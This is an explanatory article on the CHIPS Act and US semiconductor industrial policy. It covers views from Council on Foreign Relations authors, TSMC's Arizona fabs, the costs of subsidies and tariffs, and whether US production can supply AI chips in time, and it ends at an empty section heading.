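# The CFR Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on the CHIPS Act and Semiconductor Industrial Policy

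## The program, the CHIPS Act and how chips are made

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is the technology program of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, publisher and membership organization. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, or CHIPS Act, the US government pays companies to make computer chips (semiconductors) and do chip research in the United States. The law is a large example of industrial policy, the government's use of subsidies, tax credits, tariffs, purchases or ownership to build up a chosen industry. CFR authors disagree about how much the law can achieve and how reshoring, the return of production to the United States, would affect Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. AI depends on those chips for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models in data centers.

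### The program and CFR's other writers on chips

Chips are a peripheral subject for the program. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page listed the program's main subjects as hacking threats to critical infrastructure, the breakup of the global digital world into separate spheres, rules for AI and other new technologies, and relations between governments and tech companies. It did not mention semiconductors. The page named four experts: Adam Segal, who directs the program; Jim Baker, senior fellow for strategic competition; Kat Duffy, senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy; and Tony Oweke, a research fellow who works on AI.

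Segal's record comes closest to industrial policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal* biography says he wrote *Digital Dragon* (2003), on high-technology companies in China, and *Advantage* (2011), on how American innovation could meet competition from Asia, and directed a CFR task force on innovation and national security. From April 2023 to June 2024 he was a senior advisor in the State Department's cyberspace bureau. His recent work is about hacking. In September 2026, while still directing the program, he published *The Cyber Gap* with CFR colleagues Ferren and Doshi. The report covers China's threat to American networks and calls for better network defenses and consequences for Chinese operations.

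The CFR texts most directly about the CHIPS Act and Taiwan's chips come from other CFR offices, and none of their named authors is on the program's list of experts. David Sacks, who wrote a CFR post on whether China's reliance on Taiwanese chips will prevent a war, is a fellow for Asia Studies, according to the CFR podcast episode *Taiwan, China, and the Threat of War*. He is not the David Sacks who advises President Trump and whom Lawfare identifies as the president's "AI czar". Seaton Huang, who wrote for CFR on the economics of reshoring, also belonged to Asia Studies.

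*U.S. Economic Security*, published in November 2025, is the longest CFR text on the subject. It is the report of the Council on Foreign Relations' Independent Task Force on Economic Security (the Task Force), which belongs to an initiative of the Maurice R. Greenberg Center for Geoeconomic Studies, a different part of CFR from the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. The Task Force's members come from banks, technology companies, universities and former administrations, and they are solely responsible for the report's content. One of the three cochairs is Gina Raimondo, who as secretary of commerce ran the department that distributes the CHIPS Act's manufacturing money. Her former role is relevant to weighing the Task Force's judgments of the law.

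Two newer authors' ties to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) are less clear. Sherry Hsiao wrote *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, an article CFR published in September 2026. CFR printed Hsiao's name without a title or the "CFR Expert" label that it puts beside Segal's. She is probably the Sherry Hsiao whom the Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Sherry Hsiao* page describes as a public policy student from Taipei and a former officer of the Dutch government. If so, she is an outside contributor.

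Andre Slonopas does have a CFR post, as technologist in residence for 2026–27. It is a ten-month visiting fellowship that CFR's Fellowship Affairs office awards to one person a year, with money from a fund of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. So he too is not part of the program, although his research topic, the use of AI to advance chip research and manufacturing, would fit there. On December 3, 2026, CFR published his article *The Next Chip Race*, which urges public investment in chip materials other than silicon, including perovskites. According to his CFR biography, *Andre Slonopas*, he co-founded a company focused on perovskite manufacturing, but the author's note at the top of the article doesn't mention this.

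None of these people speaks for CFR, which "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy" (*CFR Welcomes 2026–27 Class of Visiting Fellows*), and its authors sometimes contradict one another.

### From design to data center

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple design chips with specialized software, laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The design then goes to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines there coat the wafer with thin films, project the circuit pattern onto it with light (a step called lithography), etch the pattern into the film, and repeat the cycle for each layer. Making a single chip takes more than 500 stages and four to six months, according to Microwave Journal.

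A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into individual chips and mounts each one on an IC substrate, the layered base that connects a packaged chip to a circuit board. This is fairly routine for ordinary chips, but AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one unit. An AI processor constantly moves data to and from memory, and it loses time and energy if the memory is far away. In the method that the Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls 2.5-D integration, the chips sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries signals between them. After the chips are tested, other factories assemble them into boards and the boards into servers.

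These steps happen in different countries, and no country can make an advanced chip alone. Most of the software and design work is American, according to a 2023 Hoover Institution study. The most sophisticated machines come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan and South Korea dominate manufacturing and packaging, and China and Southeast Asia do most of the testing.

Logic chips process data and memory chips store it, and an AI system needs both. The United States relies on Taiwan for leading-edge logic and on South Korea for leading-edge memory, according to *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*, a Congressional Research Service study by Sutter, Sargent and Singh (2023). For older types, which still go into cars and appliances, it relies on both countries and increasingly on China. "Leading-edge" refers to chips made with the most advanced process in volume use at the time,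 so a fab that qualifies when construction starts may no longer qualify when it opens. Names such as "seven-nanometer" refer to a generation of the technology and have not corresponded to the size of any actual feature of the chip for at least a decade.

*Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) traces the split between chip design and manufacturing to the 1980s. Until then, the leading American companies mostly made the chips they designed. As Japanese competitors gained market share, the US government pressed Japan into a 1986 agreement to limit its chip exports. The agreement steadied prices, as American companies had hoped, but this also made it profitable for companies in other countries to enter the market. In 1987, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened with $100 million from the Taiwanese government. It was the first foundry, a company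 that makes chips to other companies' designs. Many Silicon Valley companies came to design chips only and leave the manufacturing to foundries, most of them in Asia.

This arrangement is hard to undo because a new fab costs about $20 billion, by Bown and Wang's estimate, and because manufacturers learn by doing, getting more working chips out of each wafer as they gain experience. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, which found that unit costs fell 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. A foundry with long experience and high volume therefore has lower costs than a newcomer with identical machines. The newcomer has to sell at a loss for some time or find someone to cover the difference.

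### Market shares

US fabs made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and 13 percent in 2010, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article on TSMC. Microwave Journal puts the share at 40 percent in 1990 and around 12 percent in 2020. (The Hoover Institution dates the 37 percent to 1999, probably by mistake.) On any of these figures, nearly all of the decline was over by 2010, twelve years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. The figures count chips by where they are made. A processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan adds nothing to the American share, so they are a poor measure of the strength of US chip companies.

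The usual source for Taiwan's share of chip production is the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the CHIPS Act?*, an explainer whose text dates from 2024. It says Taiwan makes more than 60 percent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The second figure still held in 2026, when the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent. The first looks wrong as worded, since Microwave Journal gives Taiwan and South Korea together only 45 percent of world production in the late 2010s. It probably comes from Taiwan's share of the foundry business, which is close to 60 percent. The foundry business excludes companies that make chips of their own design, such as Intel and the Korean memory makers.

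The explainer put US production of high-end chips at zero in 2024. The Biden administration wanted the US to make 20 percent of the world's most advanced chips by the end of the decade.

### What the law provides

Congress authorized grants for fabs in a defense law for fiscal year 2021 and later funded them through the CHIPS Act. The act passed the Senate 64 to 33 and the House 243 to 187, and President Biden signed it on August 9, 2022.

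The CHIPS Act totals $280 billion over ten years. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), about $200 billion of that is for research, workforce and economic development programs, while the semiconductor industry gets $52.7 billion in direct funding and tax credits worth an estimated $24 billion. People often describe the whole $280 billion as chip subsidies, as Huang does in his CFR article. That figure is more than five times the direct funding, and more than three and a half times the direct funding and tax credits combined.

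The $52.7 billion covers fiscal years 2022 to 2027. Of this, $39 billion goes to the Commerce Department to help companies build and expand plants. The other $13.7 billion pays for research, including a national semiconductor technology center and an advanced packaging program, and for three smaller funds for defense, workforce training and international cooperation.

The CHIPS Act's funding is large for US industrial policy but small relative to the industry's spending. At the price Bown and Wang give for a fab, $39 billion would buy two. Companies had requested more than $70 billion by the time of the CFR explainer. Sutter and colleagues compare the US funding with the $450 billion that companies in South Korea had pledged to spend there by 2030 and with an estimated $322 billion in Chinese government outlays. If the law works, it does so by swaying private investment decisions.

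The tax credit may influence companies' decisions to build in the United States more than the grants do. It originally returned 25 percent of what a company invests in a US chip plant. In July 2025 President Trump signed a tax law that raised the rate to 35 percent for plants that enter service after 2025. Unlike the grants, the credit has no ceiling, so the $24 billion figure was only a forecast. The explainer counted more than $200 billion in announced private investment by 2024. If all of that qualified, the credit would cost more than $50 billion at the old rate and more than $70 billion at the new one. Not all of it will qualify, because the credit covers buildings and equipment but not expenses such as land, and companies do not build everything they announce. The 2022 law limited the credit to projects that begin construction before the end of 2026.

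A company that accepts a CHIPS Act grant may not expand its chip plants in China or other "countries of concern" for ten years, with some exceptions for small expansions and older types of chip. Separate export controls require a license to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and they apply to a company whether or not it has a grant. The Commerce Department also asked grant applicants for internal business information and for childcare plans for their workers. South Korea's trade minister objected to these requests in 2023.

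### The awards

The awards listed in CFR's explainer are preliminary and date from the spring of 2024. The Commerce Department signed the final contracts that November and December, and two of the three largest differ from the preliminary awards.

| Company | Preliminary grant | Final grant | Final loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.5 billion | $7.86 billion | none (preliminary: $11 billion) |
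| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion | up to $5 billion |
| Samsung | $6.4 billion | $4.75 billion | none |

Intel's grant shrank after the company won a separate contract worth about $3 billion, also funded by the CHIPS Act, to make chips for the military. Intel chose not to take the loans. Samsung received less because it had cut back its plans for Texas.

TSMC's grant was for three fabs in Arizona, on which it then planned to spend $65 billion, so the grant covered about a tenth of the cost. A 25 percent credit on the same investment would be worth up to $16 billion, more than twice the grant.

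Intel's award, the largest grant under the CHIPS Act, changed again in 2025, when the Trump administration used most of it to buy a 10 percent stake in the company. Michigan Public (2025) counts the stake among the "carrots and sticks" of Trump's second term. The government paid for most of the shares with the $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received, and for the rest with money from the military contract.

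## The case for public money and the case against it

### Segal's record on industrial policy

Adam Segal argued for industrial policy before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, but he wanted most of the money to go to research. He directed and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *Innovation and National Security* (2019), the report of an earlier task force whose members were mostly technology executives, investors and academics. They proposed raising federal spending on research and development from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year. They argued that companies do too little basic research because it is too big and risky for any one company and its benefits spread through the whole economy.

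The group also called for a "moonshot approach to industrial policy". Federal agencies, universities and companies would together choose pressing national security problems and fund research on them. The approach would support advanced semiconductors, among other technologies. The government would also coordinate early purchases where companies saw little commercial interest. The group did not want to copy China's top-down industrial policy, which it found often leads to waste, corruption and duplicated effort.

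It was less specific about factories. In 2017, 92 percent of US venture capital went to software-based technologies, up from 55 percent in 2006, because hardware companies need more money and carry more risk. The group warned that without more support for hardware manufacturing, the United States would rely increasingly on foreign companies that produce abroad. Its major recommendations did not include subsidies for commercial chip plants, which Congress chose three years later.

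Segal has since praised the law, though briefly. In *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*, Elbaum and Segal (2024) called the CHIPS Act the most consequential AI law Congress had passed, even though it isn't specifically about AI. They saw Nvidia's dependence on Taiwanese manufacturing as a long-term risk. But their advice to the incoming Trump administration covered an AI safety commission, university research and energy, not chip subsidies. In March 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations published an article by Segal and David Sacks, the Asia Studies fellow, on TSMC's plan to invest a further $100 billion in the United States.

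### When the government should step in

The Task Force makes a fuller case for public money in its 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. It argues that the government has the clearest reason to intervene when a market fails, and that two failures are the most serious for national security: too little private capital in strategically important fields, and critical supply chains concentrated too heavily in unfriendly countries.

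Leading-edge chips don't fit this test neatly. Private capital for AI is plentiful (the Task Force counts $109 billion in the United States in 2024), and Taiwan is a friendly country. Chipmaking chemicals fit better because China is a key source of them, and the Task Force directs much of its proposed new chip spending to them. To make the test cover Taiwan's fabs, the Task Force has to add that supply can also be too concentrated in friendly countries, as the COVID pandemic showed.

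A better argument for including them is that a war that cut off TSMC's supply would damage the whole economy, and no single buyer has a reason to pay in advance to prevent that. Each buyer is already getting good chips at a good price. The Task Force touches on this when it notes that markets struggle to provide common goods such as national security. It sees a choice between paying to reduce the risk now and paying more later, when tensions are higher and the country has fewer options.

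Whether the subsidies are worth the money depends on the chance of a war over Taiwan and how much of the damage the new fabs would prevent. Bloomberg estimates that such a war could cost the world economy as much as $10 trillion. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion in manufacturing grants and perhaps $70 billion in tax credits come to about $110 billion. If the new fabs would prevent a tenth of the loss, or $1 trillion, the subsidies are worth it as long as the chance of war is above 11 percent. If they would prevent only 1 percent, or $100 billion, the subsidies cost more than they save even if war is certain. This calculation leaves out the fabs' value in peacetime. The Task Force makes no such estimate. Raimondo, its cochair, has a personal interest in the answer because her department awarded the grants.

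There is good evidence that subsidies attract private money. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls the law "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment" in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (2025). Private spending on building computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion a year. Before the pandemic, it was just over $8 billion.

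Not all of this is due to the law. Companies began to announce large US projects in 2020, two years before it passed, and the AI boom would have led to some new construction anyway. The Task Force's forecasts of private investment, which come from the consulting firm McKinsey, have the same problem. They put the private investment brought in by each public dollar at $5.60 for chemical plants and $2.60 for IC substrates, but don't show how much of that money companies would have spent without help.

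Scissors also expects that returns on aid to an important industry will most likely start high and then fall, as companies lobby to keep their support and officials try to shape the market too precisely. In a decade, the chips that the law targets will no longer be advanced, and the government will have to decide whether to pay for the next generation and whether the same companies should get the money. Scissors would still expand the program, but with smaller sums than the first round.

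Sacks supported the law too, but thought it would fail without other reforms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023), he called the subsidies "a good start" that would pay off only if the United States also did the following:

- changed its immigration rules to attract and keep engineers;
- spent more on basic research;
- trained workers to run the fabs;
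- built up suppliers of inputs such as specialized gases;
- made permits easier to get.

Segal's 2019 group had already asked for the immigration and research measures. Scissors's account suggests that the government had met some of these conditions by 2025. Congress had exempted some but not all chip plants from federal environmental review, and the Commerce Department had funded some suppliers, including a silicon wafer plant in Texas. Skilled labor remained scarce, and Scissors called the shortage a threat to the program.

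### The cost of American chips

Most of the case against subsidies is about cost. Huang's *Onshoring Semiconductor Production* describes a trade-off between national security and economic efficiency. Each company in the chip supply chain specializes in one task and sells to the whole world, which has kept costs down and innovation fast. Moving production to the United States gives up part of those benefits.

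Huang gives several reasons why TSMC can make chips more cheaply in Taiwan, and opening a US fab doesn't remove any of them. TSMC's suppliers are close by, so it can repair and upgrade machines quickly. Taiwan's undervalued currency makes its exports cheaper. Some observers also point to differences in pay, training and work ethic.

The best-known figure for the cost gap comes from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, who called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". According to Huang, Chang said that chips from TSMC's Oregon fab cost 50 percent more than those from Taiwan, and predicted that moving production to the United States could double the cost of chips. The 50 percent figure is his claim about one plant, which makes much older types of chips than the new fabs in Arizona.

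More recent evidence from Arizona suggests a smaller gap. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. That is a customer's estimate of the price, which may differ from TSMC's own costs. Scissors reports that the plant's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. He gives no figure for cost, and a plant with the same yield can still have higher labor, chemical and repair costs.

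The yield helps show whether the cost gap is temporary because, as Bown and Wang point out, yields rise with experience. If inexperience were the main reason for higher US costs, a subsidy could support a new plant through its expensive early years until it could compete unaided. But if Arizona already matches Taiwan's yields, most of the remaining gap must have other causes. Some of them may shrink as suppliers follow TSMC to Arizona, but wages and the exchange rate won't change with the number of fabs there.

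The cost gap also matters more for some chips than for others. Huang expects higher manufacturing costs to raise the prices of phones, computers and AI applications. But Nvidia sells AI processors for several times what they cost to make, so it could pay 20 percent more for manufacturing and still earn a large profit. A company that sells cheap chips to carmakers has much less room to absorb such an increase. AI chips are therefore among the easiest to make profitably in the United States and among the least in need of a permanent subsidy.

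In a February 2024 article for Project Syndicate, University of Chicago economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and his coauthors argue that the CHIPS Act is so badly designed that it will probably weaken TSMC and leave the whole industry more vulnerable. They write that specialization lets each company improve at what it does best and has increased capacity at every stage of production, so the industry can cope better with sudden changes in demand.

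The point about specialization is sound, and TSMC may well get less from each engineer and dollar in Arizona than in Taiwan. But a supply chain that can handle a surge in orders can still fail if its main factories stop working, and the law addresses that danger. TSMC has also kept its core business in Taiwan. Sacks noted in 2023 that the company was investing more than $30 billion a year and had no intention of moving its research or its most advanced production abroad.

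Krueger (2022), a former chief economist of the World Bank, agrees that it makes sense to diversify the sources of chips, but doubts that large subsidies and government management will keep American chipmakers ahead of their competitors. Her objection applies to Intel more than to TSMC's Arizona fabs, which don't have to be American-owned to protect the supply of chips.

### What a construction subsidy pays for

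TSMC's grant and the original tax credit together could cover as much as $23 billion, or about 35 percent, of the $65 billion it planned to spend on three fabs in Arizona. These figures exclude loans, which TSMC would have to repay. For plants that qualify for the newer 35 percent credit, the share could reach 45 percent. If TSMC's plan grows by another $100 billion and the grant stays the same, the grant will cover only 4 percent of the total, and most of the aid will come from the tax credit.

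This is a large discount on construction, but it depends on what a company builds and doesn't grow with the number of chips it makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the three fabs at full capacity make chips that would cost $20 billion a year to produce in Taiwan. If production in Arizona costs 10 percent more, TSMC pays an extra $2 billion a year, and $23 billion in aid would cover that for about eleven years. If it costs 50 percent more, which is Chang's figure, TSMC pays an extra $10 billion a year and the aid would last just over two years. In practice the aid would run out sooner, because building a fab also costs more in the United States.

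A grant can persuade a company to build a fab, but once the fab is open and the company has the money, it decides where to make chips by comparing the running costs of its plants. If demand falls, it has reason to cut production first where those costs are highest. To stay at the leading edge, a fab also needs new investment every few years to replace its machines.

People who ran or benefited from the program seem to have understood this. Huang quotes Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, who did not think "CHIPS 1" would be enough, and Raimondo, who suspected that "continued investment" would be needed. The Council on Foreign Relations explainer on the law mentions experts who expect a second or even a third CHIPS Act. The Task Force asks Congress to extend the tax credit to projects that start after 2026 and to critical inputs such as IC substrates. That would help with future construction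 but would not lower the cost of running a plant.

### Huang's alternatives

Huang suggests several other ways to make the supply of chips safer. One is friendshoring to countries such as Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, which have lower costs than the United States and experience making, testing or packaging chips. Huang expects that these countries could still produce and ship chips during a war over Taiwan. That is less certain for Japan and South Korea than for a plant in Arizona, because both countries are close to the likely fighting and host American bases.

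Friendshoring and reshoring can work together. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* recommends "a realistic degree of onshoring" as an insurance policy, open to companies from partner countries. The Task Force would also combine the two. It would pay for U.S. factories that assemble circuit boards for AI servers, and lend $2.5 billion to American companies that make the boards themselves in countries such as India and Malaysia.

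Huang also proposes rewarding customers who buy American chips. The government could give them a tax break or require US-made chips in national security equipment. This idea addresses the operating gap most directly, because the support continues for as long as the fab sells chips. Segal's group recommended similar early government purchases in 2019, and Scissors puts lasting government demand first on his list of measures for strategic industries. The drawback is that the cost lasts as long as the support. A purchasing rule for military equipment would be cheaper than a general tax break, but the military buys too few chips to fill several large fabs.

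The harshest option Huang discusses is for Washington to threaten to withhold manufacturing equipment from Taiwan's foundries, or to stop servicing the machines they already have, unless they move more production to the United States. Huang warns that this would fundamentally damage relations with Taiwan and make Taiwan far more vulnerable to Chinese pressure. It would also put at risk the supply of chips that American companies need while the new fabs are being built.

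### Tariffs and the stake in Intel

President Trump preferred tariffs to subsidies. A Belfer Center paper quotes his attack on the CHIPS Act on Joe Rogan's podcast shortly before the 2024 election: "All you had to do is charge them tariffs." In 2025 his administration opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those going to US data centers.

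A tariff addresses the recurring cost gap. If imported chips cost 25 percent more, a US fab whose costs are 20 percent higher can compete for American customers. But those customers pay the higher prices, and the fab gets no help with sales abroad. Many chips also enter the country inside phones and servers, which a tariff on chips imported separately doesn't cover. The exemption for data centers keeps AI companies' costs down, but it also removes their incentive to buy from American fabs.

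Segal's 2019 group opposed the broad tariffs of Trump's first term, arguing that they raised the price of components for American companies and made those companies' finished products less competitive. Scissors argues that tariffs may persuade some foreign companies to produce in the United States, but not on the schedule or with the range of chips that the country wants. He would use them mainly against cheap Chinese chips. The Task Force mentions the chip investigations without endorsing or rejecting tariffs, and notes that such measures leave other parts of the AI supply chain exposed.

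The government took its stake in Intel in August 2025, in what the Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* describes as an "unprecedented demand by Washington". Taxpayers now gain if the shares rise. But because the government already owed Intel most of the money, the deal did little to improve the company's ability to build or run fabs. It also gave the government a financial interest in Intel while it was supporting Intel's competitors, TSMC and Samsung.

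The Task Force gives no verdict on this either. It cites equity stakes in private companies only as an example of new kinds of government intervention, and does not mention that the government bought its Intel shares largely with grants awarded under Raimondo.

*US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes another shift in Washington's focus by September 2026, from subsidizing foundries to supporting a broad range of the technology behind AI computing.

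## Whether US plants can supply AI in time

The Biden administration wanted the United States to make 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030. President Trump expects the country to have half of all chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029. Sherry Hsiao argues in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that even large Taiwanese investments in American plants may come too late to matter in the AI competition with China. AI models are improving quickly, most observers measure the American lead over China in months, and shortages of labor and water limit how fast the plants can grow.

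### The two targets

The Biden target is within reach if "leading-edge" is defined loosely. The CFR Task Force expects the American share to rise from 15 percent in 2024 to 23 percent by 2030. But CFR's explainer on the CHIPS Act put American production of high-end chips at zero in 2024. The two figures probably cover different chips. For example, Intel was already making fairly advanced processors of its own in Oregon that year, while TSMC's first Arizona fab only started production at the end of it.

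The definition will matter even more in 2030. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the generation after its 2-nanometer chips, in 2028, but has given no date for producing it in Arizona. If only the newest process counts, the American share in 2030 could be small even if every Arizona fab opens on schedule.

Trump's forecast covers all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances. The US share was around 12 percent in 2020, so it would have to quadruple in under a decade while Asian countries keep building. Trump bases the forecast on TSMC's commitments in Arizona, but those are for advanced logic chips, and most of the fabs will open after he leaves office.

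### TSMC's Arizona fabs

TSMC announced a $12 billion investment in Phoenix in 2020 and raised it to $40 billion in 2022 and $65 billion in 2024. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

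At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, Trump gave a higher total of $365 billion. He was counting an additional $100 billion that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had mentioned at the event. TSMC then explained that Wei meant the money announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but the White House stood by $365 billion. TSMC's figure is the better one to use because TSMC is spending the money.

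The $265 billion is for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One fab is making chips so far. The table compares the production dates TSMC (2022) first announced, the dates NIST (the Commerce Department agency that houses the CHIPS Act program) gave with the grant, and the current dates.

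| Fab | Process | Date given in 2022 | Date given with the grant | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometer class) | 2024 | first half of 2025 | producing since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 (3-nanometer class) | 2026 | 2028 | second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 (2-nanometer class and below) | not yet announced | end of the decade | end of the decade |

The first fab is a success by most measures. It has matched Taiwan's yields and, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), was contributing to profits by July 2026. Apple, its largest customer, expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. That number is a poor guide to how many AI processors the fab could make, because each one uses many times as much silicon as a phone or watch chip. But the fab can make them.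 Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the 4-nanometer process, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona.

But 4-nanometer chips are no longer leading-edge. AMD already sells server processors that TSMC makes on its 2-nanometer process and plans to have some made in Arizona, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, uses 3-nanometer chips, which TSMC can't make in Arizona until its second fab there opens.

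TSMC finished the building for the second fab in 2025, about two years before the first chips are due. Workers have to install and tune the machines, get them to work together and raise the yield. Each customer then has to test its own designs on the new line. Volumes in 2027 will be limited, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. A new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start before the second fab, in the first half of 2027.

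Some evidence suggests that TSMC is getting faster. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 Wei moved the second fab's date forward because American customers had pressed for it. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC's overseas construction now takes four to five quarters, down from about six. That would save several months per fab, but installation and testing still come afterward.

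TSMC's fifth fab would produce its first chips in 2030 if it kept the pace of the third and then needed about a year to start production. TSMC began building the third fab in April 2025 and expects to move in equipment in September 2027, 29 months later. It has announced no date for the fifth. In July 2026 TSMC was still preparing the site for the fourth fab, and Brown, citing Bloomberg, expects the four fabs that TSMC added that month to open in the 2030s.

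TSMC broke ground less than four weeks before the tax credit's deadline at the end of 2026, and the deadline may have influenced the timing. The credit could be worth about $7 billion on a $20 billion fab.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel has the other advanced logic fab in Arizona. In October 2025 it announced that the plant was operating with 18A, a process it compares to TSMC's 2-nanometer generation. If the comparison is fair, this was the most advanced chip production in the United States, ahead of TSMC's own. But the first products were Intel's laptop processors, and a company that designs chips for TSMC's process needs many months to adapt a design for Intel's. Intel planned to open the first fab at its other large project, in Ohio, in 2025, but in February of that year it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031.

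Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but delayed the project for lack of customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from the plant, which gave Samsung a reason to finish it. But Samsung has had trouble with yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, and the chips are for Tesla's own use.

For the processors that most AI companies buy, then, TSMC's schedule is the one that matters most.

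### Workers and water

Hsiao names labor and water as physical limits on expansion, and labor looks like the harder one to overcome. TSMC expected its first three fabs to employ 6,000 people. The full plan calls for more than 18,000 on site, plus 40,000 construction jobs over the course of construction, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). A local development group counts more than 140,000 people in the Phoenix area in occupations relevant to chipmaking, but many already work for Intel and other employers. TSMC offers free training for technicians, who don't need a college degree, but it can't train experienced process engineers as quickly.

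Recycling can ease the water shortage. TSMC expects to complete a plant in 2028 that will let it recycle at least 90 percent of its water in Arizona. At that rate, ten fabs would draw about as much fresh water as one fab with no recycling. Until then, the growing site will depend more on the local supply.

### From an Arizona wafer to a server

If Nvidia orders a Blackwell processor from TSMC's first Arizona fab, the blank silicon wafer comes from Japan, as do the photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to transfer the circuit pattern. China is a key source of the chemicals that clean and etch the wafer. TSMC then makes the processor in Phoenix, the step that the CHIPS Act has done most to bring to the United States.

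The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the package. Most of this memory comes from South Korea. Micron, the main American memory maker, is building a fab in Idaho, which as of June 2025 it expected to start production in 2027. It also plans to bring packaging of high-bandwidth memory to the United States. The Korean company SK Hynix has planned a plant in Indiana for 2028 that will stack memory chips, but the chips will still come from Korea.

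Advanced packaging is the biggest gap. TSMC does this work mainly in Taiwan, so an AI processor made in Arizona has to go there for packaging before anyone can use it. TSMC broke ground on an Arizona packaging plant in April 2026 and wants to offer its main packaging method for AI chips there before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, agreed in 2024 to work with TSMC at a plant it was planning in nearby Peoria. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses its own methods, so Nvidia would have to redesign the package to use them.

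TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Arizona may therefore gain its first advanced packaging capacity but only a small share of the total.

The packaged chip sits on an IC substrate from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and the US has little capacity to make these substrates. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded $75 million to Absolics, a Korean-owned company, for a plant in Georgia that would make substrates from glass, a newer material.

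Another factory mounts the chip on a printed circuit board. China and Taiwan do most of the design, manufacturing and assembly of these boards, and the Task Force finds that the cost difference is still too large for companies to justify moving this work to the United States. The final assembly of servers is easier to move. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to build AI computers in Texas with two Taiwanese companies, Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. Those plants still need parts from all the earlier steps.

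Hsiao's examples show how many Taiwanese companies help make AI hardware. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan. AMD's competing system, Helios, relies on Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries to package chips and on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec to build servers. OpenAI designed its first AI chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom but turned to TSMC to make it, so an AI company can stop depending on Nvidia and still depend on TSMC.

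The figure of 150 partners doesn't show how many make something no one else can supply, or how many have factories outside Taiwan. But a server is useless with one part missing, so a few irreplaceable partners would be enough to support Hsiao's point.

Hsiao is right about timing for roughly the next two years. Until the packaging plants open, probably in 2028 or later, a war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would stop most production of AI processors even if the Phoenix fabs kept running. If the competition with China reaches its decisive stage before then, the Arizona plants will have contributed little.

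It is much less clear that the competition has such a stage. If it continues into the 2030s, and AI companies still need new chips every year, the later fabs will matter a great deal. Arizona's slow start also does little harm to American AI companies as long as Taiwan keeps shipping, because they can keep training their models on Taiwanese chips. The delay would hurt them only if the supply from Taiwan failed before the Arizona fabs were ready, so the case for hurrying depends more on the risk of a conflict than on the speed of AI progress.

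### The Task Force's plan for the inputs

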